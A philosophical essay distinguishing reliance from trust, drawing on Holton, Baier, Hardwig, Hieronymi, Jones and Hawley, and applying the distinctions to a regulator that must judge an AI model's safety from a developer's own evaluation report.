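# Reliance and Trust as Distinct Attitudes Toward Sources of Safety Evidence

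## Depending on safety evidence that someone else produced

Reliance and trust are two attitudes that people take toward those whose word they depend on. To rely on someone, in the philosopher Richard Holton's sense, is to plan and act on the supposition that they will do something, or that they are right, whether or not one is sure of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. They agree more that someone who trusted can be betrayed, and not just disappointed like someone who merely relied. The difference matters whenever someone has to make a decision using evidence that someone else gathered, as in the oversight of AI.

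Suppose a regulator must decide whether a new AI model may go on sale, and the model's developer has sent in a report. The main finding is that the model falls below a danger threshold because it cannot give the kind of help that would let a team build a new biological weapon. The developer designed the tests and ran them on its own machines, using a version of the model without the safeguards in the public version. It hired the specialists who graded the answers, and it decided what went into the report. The regulator has the report and the public version of the model, and must decide without being able to repeat the tests.

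The developer here is the regulator's *source*. A source is any person, organisation or instrument from which someone gets evidence they did not produce. The test results, the risk assessment and the argument from them to the conclusion are *safety evidence*. Sending the report is *testimony*, which in philosophy means telling someone that something is so, whether in writing or in speech.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of a higher threshold, CB-2, which a model reaches when it can substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In November it reached the same verdict on the next model, Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable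 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that verdict. He quotes an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model and graders scored their reports. No report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher score would have changed the verdict. His question is fair, because an outsider takes from the developer both the score and the judgement that it is low enough, and is badly placed to check either.

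Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. In the example, anyone judging the model would like to know whether the developer filtered the training data, and how well, because filtering can keep a model from picking up knowledge about biological threats. Testing the public product does not supply all the missing information, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with outside assessment of AI companies, gives reasons to expect outsiders to miss more in future. Developers may run certain dangerous systems only in-house, or give versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers. They may also publish less about risks because the details would help people trying to break the safeguards, which makes it harder for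 a regulator to tell whether a developer that publishes very little is being careful or evasive.

### Why the dependence is unavoidable

People also depend on others' evidence outside AI, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nobody in a complex society can avoid it. Evidence exists for most of what people believe about lung cancer or carburettors, but most of the believers do not have it, and no one could collect it all. Suppose A has the evidence for a claim and B does not. B may never have investigated the claim, may lack the skill to do so, and may be unable to assess or even understand A's results. Hardwig held that B can still believe the claim rationally, so long as B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe it. Otherwise, he argued, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational and, absurdly,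 the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be.

Experts also have to depend on evidence that other people produced. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. The work took about 50 person-years of building and improving equipment, then perhaps another 50 of collecting data. Five groups of physicists examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted, and one of those groups spent about 60 person-years on it. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. Even a genius who lived long enough to do all the work alone would have finished too late for the result to be useful, since one participant expected a better technique within three years. A regulator that tried to redo every test on every model would have the same problem and less time, given that only about two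 months separated Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5.2.

Hardwig concluded from this that B's reasons are evidence about A rather than evidence for the claim. When B learns that A has studied the matter, the case for the claim gets no stronger, because it still rests on A's studies. Hardwig conceded that this conclusion depends on delicate questions about what counts as evidence, but insisted that B's reasons depend on A's either way. In the example, the regulator knows very little about the model at first hand, and most of what it does know at first hand is about the developer, such as its staff, its earlier reports, and what it stands to gain or lose. Asking another expert to vouch for the developer adds a link to the chain, but someone at the end of the chain must still have the evidence.

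The regulator differs from Hardwig's layman because it may employ people who could run and judge the tests if the developer let them in. Its dependence comes more from lack of access and time than from ignorance. Hardwig thought that a rational layman should usually defer to the expert, but he allowed exceptions where the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or will not admit a mistake. He added that such suspicions matter more when they come from a layman than from a peer, because peers can test an argument on its merits and will discover a colleague's bias. A developer reporting on a model it wants to sell always has a stake in the outcome, so Hardwig's exception is the normal case for the regulator. His argument establishes that the regulator must depend on others for much of its evidence, but it doesn't establish that the regulator should believe a particular developer.

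It also leaves open what attitude the dependent party has to take. Philosophers, including Kappel (2014) in *Believing on Trust*, often treat Hardwig's cases as cases of believing on trust. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, objects that scientists need one another's testimony but don't necessarily have to trust one another, since a weaker attitude, which he calls reliance, may be enough. Even if one rejects his conclusion, he is right that the step from dependence to trust needs its own argument.

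### What the regulator might be counting on

Suppose that the regulator accepts the report and approves the model. Why did it accept the report?

A regulator may rely on a developer's safety report because it reasons that a false report would bring a ruinous fine, so the developer will have taken care to send a true one. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the starting point for much of the later philosophy of trust, describes a similar case. Shoppers learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. They have to eat, so they keep buying there and count on the new security guards to deter poisoners. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. If the report proves false, the regulator learns that it misjudged the developer's incentives. Either the fine was too small or the developer thought it was unlikely to be caught, and the remedy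 is to raise the fine or convince the developer that it is more likely to be caught. The regulator may punish the developer for breaking a rule, but it can hardly complain that the developer let it down, because it never expected honesty for any reason except the fine.

The regulator may instead have relied on the developer's record, expecting the tenth report to be accurate because the previous nine were. In another of Baier's examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. A regulator that relied on the record would treat a false report as new data, lower its estimate of the developer's accuracy, and ask what was different this time. Perhaps the model was of a new kind, and the old tests no longer caught the problems they used to.

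In the remaining case, the developer promised the regulator that it would test the model as hard as it knew how and report whatever it found, and the regulator believed it. If the report turns out to be false, it matters why. If the developer tested hard and disclosed everything, but the tests missed something that nobody knew to look for, then it kept its promise and the regulator has no grievance, even though the answer was wrong. If the developer left out the worst results, it owes the regulator an explanation, and the regulator has grounds to doubt whatever else the developer has told it about this model and others.

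A real regulator would probably have all these reasons at once. Baier noticed the same mixture in the shop's customers, who rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and may also trust him not to want them harmed. The mixture is invisible until a report fails, because any one of the reasons could have led to the same approval. A regulator that has misunderstood its own reasons will then fix the wrong thing. For example, it might raise fines when honest people ran a test that missed the danger, or require a better test when the developer hid results.

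### Attitude, property and act

Everyday talk about "trust in AI companies" conflates trust with trustworthiness. *Trust* is an attitude, which in the example the regulator would hold, while *trustworthiness* is a property that the developer has or lacks. Either can occur without the other, as when people trust a swindler or fail to trust a scrupulous newcomer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when its target really is trustworthy. If a developer with a spotless reputation is secretly cheating, the regulator's trust in it may be fully justified but not well-grounded.

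Approving the model is an act rather than an attitude or a property, and it is compatible with almost any attitude toward the developer. A regulator that thinks the developer would lie if it could get away with it may still approve the model because it is confident that fines will deter lying. Another regulator may trust the developer completely and refuse because the report describes more risk than the regulator is willing to allow. The decision alone therefore doesn't show whether a regulator trusts the developer.

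*Reliability* is also a property, and an easier one to have than trustworthiness. A source is reliable if it dependably gets things right or does what people expect of it, so even a thermometer can be reliable. A trustworthy person must at least be competent and willing to do what others trust them to do, and on some views must also be willing for the right kind of reason. A developer whose reports are accurate only because it fears fines is reliable for as long as that fear lasts. Whether it is also trustworthy depends on whether trustworthiness requires the right kind of reason.

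People can decline to rely on a source without distrusting it. A University of St Andrews page on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's work gives the example of a table. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, but it would be strange to say that anyone distrusts it. Similarly, a regulator that asks for a second set of tests because the stakes are high has not accused the developer of anything, even if the developer takes it that way.

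### The shelf and the promise

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells a standard illustration, also from Hawley, of how reliance and trust differ. If someone relies on a shelf to support a vase and the shelf gives out, it makes sense for them to feel disappointed, but not betrayed by the shelf. If they had instead left the vase with a friend who promised to look after it and then sold it, the loss would be the same, but the friend would owe them an apology and resentment would make sense. According to Metapsychology's review of Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy*, misplaced reliance may cause annoyance, but it does not warrant the feelings of betrayal and demands for accountability that misplaced trust can lead to.

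This gives a rough test, which is to ask what response would be fitting if the source failed. If only disappointment would be fitting, the person was relying on the source, but if a sense of betrayal would be, the person was trusting it. By this test, a regulator that counted on the fines was relying on the developer, roughly as the owner relies on the shelf. A regulator that took the developer's word was closer to trusting it, as the owner trusts the friend.

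The test needs checking against harder cases before anyone bases much on it. Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the later literature for ignoring "let down". The criticism seems right. A friend who forgets a lunch date has let someone down, but calling that a betrayal would be an exaggeration. If many ordinary breaches of trust are like the forgotten lunch, then betrayal is too strong a criterion for identifying trust.

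The two examples are also extreme cases, which accounts for much of their force. The shelf has no intentions and promised nothing, while the friend made a promise and presumably cared about the owner. A developer is a company, so it can make a promise and break it, but it is much less clear that it can feel goodwill toward anyone, or that a government agency can be betrayed.

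## What it is to rely on a source

The owner of the vase relied on both the friend and the shelf, since in each case they acted on the supposition that the vase would be safe. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton writes that to rely on something happening "I need to work around the supposition that it will". A regulator relies on the developer's report if it bases its next actions on the main finding. It approves the model, sends its inspectors to other companies, and makes no special preparations for someone using the model to build a weapon.

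### Belief, prediction, hope and dependence

Someone can believe a report without relying on it. An official in a country where the developer doesn't sell the model might believe every word of the report but have no decision to make that depends on it. People can also rely on things they don't believe. Facundo Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, describes a smoker who has tried and failed to quit. He doesn't believe he will succeed this time, but his health is getting worse, so he resolves to quit and acts on the supposition that his resolution will work.

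Alonso's explanation is that belief and reliance have different standards of success. A belief is correct if it is true, whereas reliance is correct if it gives "sensible guidance", meaning that it steers a person's reasoning in a way that serves their ends. Often reliance can do this only if the supposition is true, as when a climber relies on a rope to hold. But Alonso also counts a mathematician as relying on a claim when she assumes it to derive a contradiction, and her assumption guides her to the proof she wants even though it is false.

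That example uses the word more broadly than Holton does, because the mathematician isn't planning on the claim being true. Andrew Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, objects that taking something for granted isn't enough for reliance, because one's project must also depend on it in practice. This seems right for regulators. An official who supposes that a report is right and works out what would follow is only reasoning. The regulator starts relying on the report when it does something that will go badly if the report is wrong.

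Reliance is also different from prediction. In one of Kirton's cases, Merkel has no option but to count on Trump to bring her antacids, and she acts on the basis that he will, despite a sinking feeling that he won't. Kirton also notes that people can take a negative view by disbelieving a claim or distrusting a person, but they can't "disrely" on anything; they can only not rely on it. Kirton takes this as a sign that reliance is something people do rather than a forecast.

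Hope is easier to separate from reliance. A walker relies on a dry forecast if she leaves her umbrella at home because of it, but not if she takes the umbrella and hopes she won't need it. Similarly, a regulator isn't relying on the developer if it hopes the developer tested for a danger the report never mentions, but orders its own test in case the developer didn't.

The hardest line to draw is between relying on something and merely depending on it causally. Matthew Noah Smith's *Reliance* (2010) offers an account that Kirton sets out as two conditions. Someone relies on a state of affairs if their plan can't succeed without it and they don't intend to bring it about themselves. Suppose you must return a library book tonight to avoid a fine. You rely on the library being open late, but you don't rely on yourself to put the book in the slot, because you intend to do that.

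Smith then distinguishes *internal* reliance, where the person regards the two conditions as satisfied, from *external* reliance, where they are satisfied whether or not the person knows it. In Kirton's example, a man driving to the library externally relies on his car's fuel injector, even if he has never heard of fuel injectors. Kirton objects that this makes reliance absurdly common. The trip also requires that the driver's parents met, and he can't now intend to bring that about, so by Smith's conditions he relies on that too.

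On Holton's definition, the driver depends on the fuel injector but doesn't rely on it, because he makes no supposition about it. Smith's external sense is still useful for thinking about safety evidence. If a developer's graders used a faulty scoring sheet, the regulator's approval depended on that sheet even though nobody at the regulator knew it existed. A regulator can check only what it knows about. When it asks what would have to be true for its approval to be safe, it becomes aware of things it already depended on, so that any reliance on them is now deliberate and it can check them.

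### How much doubt reliance allows

On some accounts, people cannot rely on what they doubt. Philip Pettit (2004) holds that relying on others means acting on a belief about them, held with a degree of confidence that "clearly exceeds 0.5". In *An Analysis of Reliance*, Oliver Black (2017) also requires belief. On his analysis, someone who relies on something being true must act toward a goal, believe that the action will achieve the goal only if that thing is true, and believe that it is true.

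Kirton has a good counterexample. He imagines being trapped at the bottom of a cliff with the tide coming in when a friend at the top lowers a flimsy-looking rope. He wouldn't normally count on it to hold his weight, but now he has to climb it, and he makes every move on the assumption that it will hold. Pettit could reply that this is gambling on the rope rather than relying on it. Ordinary speech gives him some support, since a sensible friend would say "I wouldn't rely on that rope" if there were no emergency. But that remark is advice about whether to rely on the rope, and such advice would make no sense if relying on a doubtful rope were impossible.

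A little arithmetic shows why no fixed level of confidence will do as a guide to when relying is sensible. Let *p* be the probability that the source is right, *G* the gain from relying on it if it is, *L* the loss if it isn't, and *N* the value of not relying. Relying is worth it, on a simple reckoning of expected value, when

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *N*.

For the man under the cliff, staying put is as bad as falling, so *N* equals −*L* and any chance that the rope holds is enough. Pettit's threshold is far too high in his case. It is far too low for a regulator that would lose a hundred times as much by approving a dangerous model as it would gain by approving a safe one, and would lose nothing by refusing. That regulator should rely on the report only if it is more than about 99% confident that the report is right.

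Some philosophers would set a much stricter standard for relying well. *Partial reliance* (2022) draws from Timothy Williamson's work the norm that relying on a claim in practical reasoning is appropriate if and only if one knows it. A regulator rarely knows that a model is below a danger threshold, and even Anthropic was not certain about Mythos 5.1. A defender of the norm could say that the regulator should reason from something weaker that it does know, such as that the model is probably below the threshold. That is good advice when the regulator is deciding what to do, but an approval based on it will still turn out badly if the model is not in fact below the threshold.

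### Practical reasons and Marušić's puzzle

Alonso's conditions for justified reliance fit the regulator better. The person must have a goal and good reason to believe that relying is a means to it. When relying will serve the goal only if the supposition is true, the person must also lack sufficient evidence that it is false. Belief, by contrast, requires sufficient evidence that the supposition is true. When the evidence is insufficient either way, practical considerations can settle whether to rely. Alonso writes in *What is reliance?* (2014) that people typically form and revise reliance, unlike belief, in response to pragmatic considerations.

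A regulator can have many practical reasons to rely on a developer's report. There may be no better source, the law may set a date for the decision, or repeating the tests might cost more than the regulator's yearly budget. None of these reasons would justify relying on a report that the regulator had strong evidence was false. The regulator's goal also matters. If it only wants to meet the date, relying on the report will achieve that whether or not the report is true. But relying on the report helps keep dangerous models off the market only if the report is right, so a regulator with that goal also has to care about the evidence.

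Now consider trust. A person who needs a babysitter tonight has a strong reason to rely on the only one available, but needing a babysitter doesn't seem to be a reason to trust her. Berislav Marušić's *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* (2017) turns this observation into a puzzle. It comes from three claims that are each plausible:

1. Trusting someone involves relying on them.
2. People rely in light of reasons that show it worthwhile to rely.
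3. People do not trust in light of reasons that show it worthwhile to trust.

If relying on the babysitter is part of trusting her, it is odd that a good reason to rely on her is no reason to trust her.

Strictly speaking, the three claims can all be true, because trust might combine reliance with some further attitude, and a practical reason might support only the reliance. Marušić instead proposes that reliance consists in action, and that trust consists in a belief held from what Holton calls the participant stance, which is roughly the way people regard those they hold responsible. On this account, trust is grounds for reliance and doesn't contain it, much as believing that it will rain is grounds for taking an umbrella. A parent can also have other grounds for relying on a babysitter.

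This solution has the advantage of making sense of the ordinary explanation "I relied on her because I trusted her", which would be partly circular if trusting her already included relying on her. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) also rejects the view that trust is a form of reliance. It describes trust as a belief about what would happen if one *were* to rely on the other person, which one could have without ever relying on them.

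Holton would avoid the puzzle by denying the claim about trust. He thinks people can decide to trust for practical reasons.

### Trusting because it would be useful

Holton's example is the trust circle, an exercise from drama classes. One person closes her eyes and stands in a ring of others, who spin her around until she loses her bearings. She then falls backwards with her arms down so that they can catch her. Before falling, she weighs up what to do, and Holton says we should take this for what it feels like, a decision about whether to trust. She may decide to trust the others even though she is very unsure that they will catch her.

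In *The Reasons of Trust*, Pamela Hieronymi (2008) gives two readings of this moment. The woman in the circle might conclude that the others *will* catch her. She may still be afraid, but she regards the fear as irrational and tries to talk herself out of it. Hieronymi calls this full-fledged trust. Or she might remain in doubt and let herself fall because refusing would hurt people's feelings, or because the group needs to build trust. Her fear is then reasonable, and she can only decide that the fall is worth the risk. Hieronymi calls this *entrusting* herself to the others, and argues that it is less than trusting them.

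Hieronymi starts from the claim that fully trusting someone to do something includes believing that they will do it. People can believe something only for reasons they take to bear on whether it is true. In a trust fall, whether trusting would be useful, kind or good for the group has no bearing on whether the others will catch the person who falls. So usefulness can't be someone's reason for fully trusting. It can be a reason to act, such as by falling, handing over money or signing a form. Hieronymi adds that the more a person needs such reasons to make up for missing confidence, the less they trust.

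The argument matters most where someone asks to be believed. Suppose a friend at work is accused of a serious mistake and tells you she didn't make it. You could give her the benefit of the doubt and treat her as innocent, but she wants you to believe her. Holton thought that you could decide to trust her to speak sincerely and knowledgeably, and come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi replies that such a belief would be unstable. You would know that you had decided to trust her for the sake of the friendship, which has nothing to do with who made the mistake, and if you were rational you would drop the belief. By the same reasoning, a regulator can approve a model to keep up good relations with a developer, but it can't believe the developer's report for that reason.

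One way to resist is to deny that only evidence can support belief. In *Two Arguments for Evidentialism*, Jonathan Way says pragmatists hold that incentives for believing something can be reasons to believe it. He thinks one popular argument for evidentialism, the opposite view, fails, though he goes on to discuss another. *Against the New Evidentialists* collects cases on the pragmatists' side, including one from Marušić's earlier work. If nobody can sincerely promise to stay married without believing that they will, then people who make that promise may have good reason to believe they will keep it, even when the statistics are discouraging. But that belief is about the believer's own future conduct, which is partly up to them. A regulator has no control over whether a developer hid its worst results, and it would be making an obvious mistake if it believed the developer's report because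 believing was convenient.

The opening claim, that full trust includes belief, is easier to resist. Hieronymi describes a more "liberal" notion, on which people trust to the extent that they risk betrayal. If you hand something precious to a person you have little confidence in, you trust that person a great deal in the liberal sense but hardly at all in hers. She defends her stricter notion with a case in which you tell a friend a secret. In one version, you are fully confident that he will keep it. In the other, you have real doubts but tell him because you think friends ought to trust each other. If he tells everyone, the betrayal seems worse in the confident case, although the secret and the wrong are the same. If he learned of your doubts, he might well feel somewhat distrusted, even though you told him the secret.

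This is good evidence that the stricter notion describes something people care about. It doesn't show that the looser use of "trust" is wrong, and Hieronymi presents her notion as a refinement of the ordinary one rather than the only correct one.

### Lending the car to a teenager

Therapeutic trust looks like a counterexample to Hieronymi. The philosopher Victoria McGeer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes parents who trust their teenagers with the house or the family car. The parents believe their children may well abuse that trust, but hope being trusted will make them more responsible in time. Their reason for trusting seems to be what trusting will achieve.

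Hieronymi discusses parents who lend their teenager the car partly to avoid another drive to the soccer field and partly to encourage trust between them. Avoiding the drive is clearly a reason for handing over the keys rather than for *trusting* the teenager. She thinks the same is true of the wish to encourage trust, which only looks different because it mentions trust. The parents trust the teenager to the extent that they believe he will drive carefully, and beyond that they are taking a risk for a good cause. In *The practical rationality of trust*, Paul Faulkner (2014) treats trusting as a kind of action, but he also concludes that wanting to achieve some end isn't enough for trust. In his view, to trust someone to do something is to expect them to act for certain reasons.

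The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that therapeutic trust is unusual because failure is likely to disappoint the parents without betraying them. That may be true of parents who privately expected the teenager to dent the car. It is less convincing for parents who told him they were counting on him and heard him promise to be home by eleven. They could feel betrayed even if they had doubted him all along. Anyone who identifies trust by the possibility of betrayal would then have to count these parents as trusting, which is awkward. Hieronymi can accept the betrayal and still deny the trust, because she allows that people can be betrayed by someone they didn't trust at all, such as a dastardly politician.

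Her account also explains why the method is delicate. If the teenager knows that his parents doubt him, the loan of the car may inspire him to earn their trust when he thinks the doubts are fair, but he may resent it as a lesson disguised as a favour when he thinks they are unfair. He cares what his parents believe about him, which the loan alone doesn't show.

A regulator might try the same thing with a new developer, inspecting it lightly in the hope that it will live up to the treatment. This could be reasonable when little is at stake. But the parents are risking their own car, as well as other people on the road, while a regulator is mostly risking the safety of people who never agreed to it.

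### Relying under a deadline

Suppose the law gives the regulator thirty days to decide on the new model, and repeating the developer's tests would take ninety. The regulator has no sign that the report is false, the developer is the only source, and rejecting the model would keep a useful product from people who need it. If the likely harm from a mistake is small enough, relying on the report is justified. *The Problem of Trust* notes that reliance can be forced, whereas trust involves willingness to rely. The regulator here is nearly forced to rely on the report.

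The deadline has no bearing on whether the developer ran the tests honestly. If the legislature extended the period to 120 days, the regulator would lose much of its reason for relying on the report without checking it, but the developer's honesty wouldn't change. So the regulator shouldn't treat its own approval as a sign that the developer deserves trust, or let later officials do so. It would do better to record that it relied on the report because time was short, and to repeat the tests once it has the ninety days.

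## What trust adds to reliance

A regulator that approves a model because time is short relies on the developer but may not trust it at all. A few writers think trust requires nothing beyond reliance. Others think it also requires the trusted person to act from the right motive, such as goodwill rather than fear. Still others think almost any motive will do, and that trust depends instead on the truster's attitude or on what the truster has a right to expect. Suppose a developer reports honestly only because it fears a fine. The regulator can rely on that developer, but can't trust it if trust requires a better motive than fear. If trust doesn't require one, perhaps the regulator can do both.

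### Goodwill

For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill toward you, rather than on their habits, their fear or anger, or motives that have nothing to do with you. Kant's neighbours relied only on his habit of taking walks, since he didn't walk for their benefit. A comedian depends on an audience's reactions and a blackmailer on a victim's, but neither is trusting anyone.

Baier's account explains why trust is risky. People need help looking after most of the things they value, and anyone in a position to look after something can also harm it. As a first approximation, Baier calls trust "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Trusting people also gives them some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has exceeded those limits and acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant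 well. A developer that tests its own model also has a great deal of discretion.

Holton objected with the example of a confidence trickster, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The trickster relies on your goodwill, because his plan works only if you are kind enough to give him your money, but he doesn't trust you. Zac Cogley's answer is that trust involves believing that the other person *owes* you goodwill. The trickster doesn't believe that his victim owes him anything, so he doesn't count as trusting. But this answer makes being owed goodwill at least as important to trust as the goodwill itself.

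Critics also deny that trust requires goodwill. Baier's own examples include asking a stranger for directions and surrendering under a white flag to enemies whom one trusts not to shoot, though such enemies seem to have little goodwill. She allows that the goodwill may be minimal, and Karen Jones, who defended a version of the account in 1996, took goodwill to include benevolence and conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. Jones later decided that a definition this broad made goodwill a "meaningless catchall". But a narrow definition excludes trust in the enemy soldiers, in most strangers, and in a specialist at a developer who tests carefully because she takes pride in her work and doesn't think about the regulator.

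Jones's early account also differed from Baier's in treating trust as an attitude of optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the thought "she is counting on me" will move that person favourably. This expectation helps to explain why trust is sometimes unwelcome, since people may well mind being counted on even though nobody minds being credited with goodwill.

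The optimism is a drawback in some settings. Jones, quoted in the 2017 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says it "restricts the inferences we will make" about what someone is likely to do. When a friend is late, a person who trusts her doesn't conclude that she has no regard for other people's feelings. That is a good way to treat a friend, but a regulator with the same attitude toward a developer might assume that a missing test result was an honest mistake.

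### The participant stance

Holton explains trust by the truster's attitude rather than the trusted person's motives. He thinks trust adds the participant stance to reliance, which means that the truster treats the other person as responsible for their actions and not as an object. Someone who trusts is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails them and grateful if they come through. The trickster has no such readiness. He may be frustrated if his victim keeps her money, but he can hardly think that she has betrayed him.

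Jones and Philip Nickel object that a readiness to feel betrayed doesn't explain when the feeling would be justified. Suppose one of Kant's neighbours had taken the participant stance toward him and felt betrayed on the morning he slept in. The neighbour would be making a mistake, but Holton's account doesn't identify it.

Hawley argues that her partner could come to rely on her to make dinner every night, and regard her as a fully responsible person, without trusting her to make it. He might know that she would hate dinner to become a matter of trust between them. Holton can reply that the partner doesn't meet Holton's conditions for trust, because he isn't ready to feel betrayed over dinner. That seems correct, but it doesn't explain why the partner would be wrong to feel betrayed.

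Margaret Urban Walker's account comes closer to an explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people who trust others expect them to act as they *should*, not just as they probably will. Kant's neighbours had good grounds to predict his walk, but he had no duty to take it. Walker also allows a trustworthy person almost any motive, including "fear of penalties for poor performance". On Baier's view, a regulator that counts only on a developer's fear isn't trusting it, but on Walker's view that developer may still be trustworthy if it does what it should.

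### Why fear and self-interest may not be enough

Jones's later *From Trust to Trustworthiness* contains a strong argument against Walker on this point. Jones asks why people need a concept of trust when they already have one of reliance. People who live beside a river can build embankments, but the river can't take into account, as another person could, that they are counting on it not to flood. Jones thinks the purpose of calling people trustworthy is to pick out this kind of responsiveness and encourage it.

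Jones defines trustworthiness accordingly. B is trustworthy with respect to A in some domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and, if A counted on B there, B would take that as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason is hard to outweigh, though it needn't override everything else. A friend may respond this way out of affection and a doctor out of conscientiousness, which explains why goodwill seemed so important to Baier even though Jones doesn't make it a separate requirement for trust.

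Fear can't serve the same purpose. A frightened person keeps careful track of what you expect from her and tries to provide it, but she does so because she might be punished. Jones asks us to imagine that she is as afraid of you as ever but knows that, this time, she won't suffer for letting you down. The fact that you are counting on her will not move her then.

A regulator could similarly look at what a developer reports when the law sets no penalty for silence. If the developer is just as thorough then, fear of fines can't fully explain its reporting, although fear for its reputation might.

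One objection to Jones's definition is that people often trust others who don't know it, as Baier noticed, and nobody can respond to a dependence they don't know about. Jones can reply that her definition concerns what B *would* do, so B may be trustworthy toward people who have never yet counted on B. But that doesn't cover someone who is already counting on B without B's knowledge. This gap hardly matters between a regulator and a developer, because the developer knows why it is sending the report. It matters more for members of the public, who may be depending on the honesty of a company they have never heard of.

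Jones also points out that people can count on someone for incompatible things. When a spy infiltrates a genocidal army, its officers count on him to help their cause while the resistance counts on him to wreck it, and he can't be trustworthy to both. Developers have a milder version of this problem, since investors may be counting on an early release while the regulator is counting on a full account of anything that might delay it. So when we ask whether a developer is trustworthy, we need to say to whom.

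Russell Hardin thinks self-interest can be enough for trust if it takes the right form. On his view, to trust someone is to expect that their interests "encapsulate" yours, meaning that they have their own reasons to take your interests into account, typically because they want the relationship to continue. An attraction of this view is that people can often work out a stranger's self-interest when they know nothing else about the stranger's motives. A regulator may not know what a developer's executives care about, but it knows they will return with another model in a few months.

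The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges Hardin's definition with the case of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so he can daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in not being objectified, but since they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore that interest without endangering the relationship. He is trustworthy by Hardin's definition, though the women would surely disagree if they found out why they had their jobs.

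A defender of Hardin might answer that trust is always limited in scope. Perhaps the women trusted their employer to pay them on time and be civil, and he did both. But he still seems reliable rather than trustworthy, because they would have a grievance about his reasons. An account based only on whether he served the interests they expected him to serve can't explain that grievance.

Jones makes a related objection using an example that Hardin took from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer make money together by borrowing army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the last loan and denies they ever had an arrangement. Jones takes this to show that Trifonov was never responding to the officer's dependence on him, even while the partnership lasted. Hardin could fairly reply that his theory predicts the outcome, since the officer should have expected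 trouble once Trifonov had nothing more to gain. This is excellent advice about when to rely on someone. A regulator should be particularly careful with a developer that is about to leave the market, because the developer has much less reason to care what the regulator thinks of it.

### Commitment and distrust

On Hawley's account, as Joshua Kelsall describes it in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, you trust a person to do something if you think she has a commitment to do it and you rely on her to keep that commitment. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

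The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two cases that show the difference a commitment makes. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much food to work because she is a bad judge of quantities, and you eat what is left over. You rely on her for lunch, but you don't trust her to bring it, because she never committed to feeding you. Now suppose you enjoy eating together, and she has told you her plans for tomorrow's lunch and heard how much you are looking forward to it. If that amounts to a commitment, it seems reasonable for you to feel betrayed and expect an apology when she brings nothing. You would be just as hungry if she brought nothing in the first case, and her feelings toward you needn't differ between the two.

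Hawley's idea also gives the right answer in the earlier examples. Kant made no commitment to his neighbours, the trickster doesn't believe that his victim has committed to giving him money, and Hawley's partner knows that she never committed to making dinner every night.

Commitments in her sense can be trivial, unspoken or even unwelcome, and they can come with a job. They needn't be made to the person who trusts: if your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party, you can trust the friend to keep that promise. Answering a question can also commit someone to honesty, as when a host tells a guest whether there are any beers in the fridge. So a developer may commit itself to telling the truth just by answering a regulator's question, at least if companies can have commitments as people do.

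Hawley thinks that a good theory of trust should also explain distrust. People who leave a busy colleague alone are not relying on her help, but they aren't insulting her. If they distrusted her for no good reason and she found out, she would probably be hurt or angry. Hawley, as quoted in Metapsychology, holds that people who discover they have wrongly distrusted someone should respond with remorse and an apology. Distrust therefore has to be more than non-reliance. Hawley points out that we can distrust someone who is merely careless, which counts against the suggestion from goodwill accounts that the extra part is an expectation of ill will. She defines distrusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and yet not relying on them to meet it.

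This definition is too broad. Jason D'Cruz imagines a financier who buys insurance that pays out if certain borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and doesn't rely on them to do it, but it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them.

The same difficulty arises when a regulator has no doubts about a developer's commitment to honest reporting but repeats the tests because the stakes are high. Taken literally, Hawley's definition implies that the regulator distrusts the developer.

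The obvious repair is to define distrust as non-reliance that comes from doubting whether the person will meet the commitment. D'Cruz similarly describes distrust as a tendency to withdraw from reliance because one sees the other person as malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity. Hawley could accept this sort of repair without giving up anything important in her account of trust.

Andrew Kirton's counterexample to her account of trust is more troublesome. An enlisted man's ship has sunk, and he is struggling in the water when navy rescuers arrive. Their duty is to save the officers first, but the officers are relatively safe in lifeboats. The man trusts the rescuers to ignore that duty and help the drowning men. He feels betrayed when they save the officers first, so he seems to have trusted them to act *against* their commitment.

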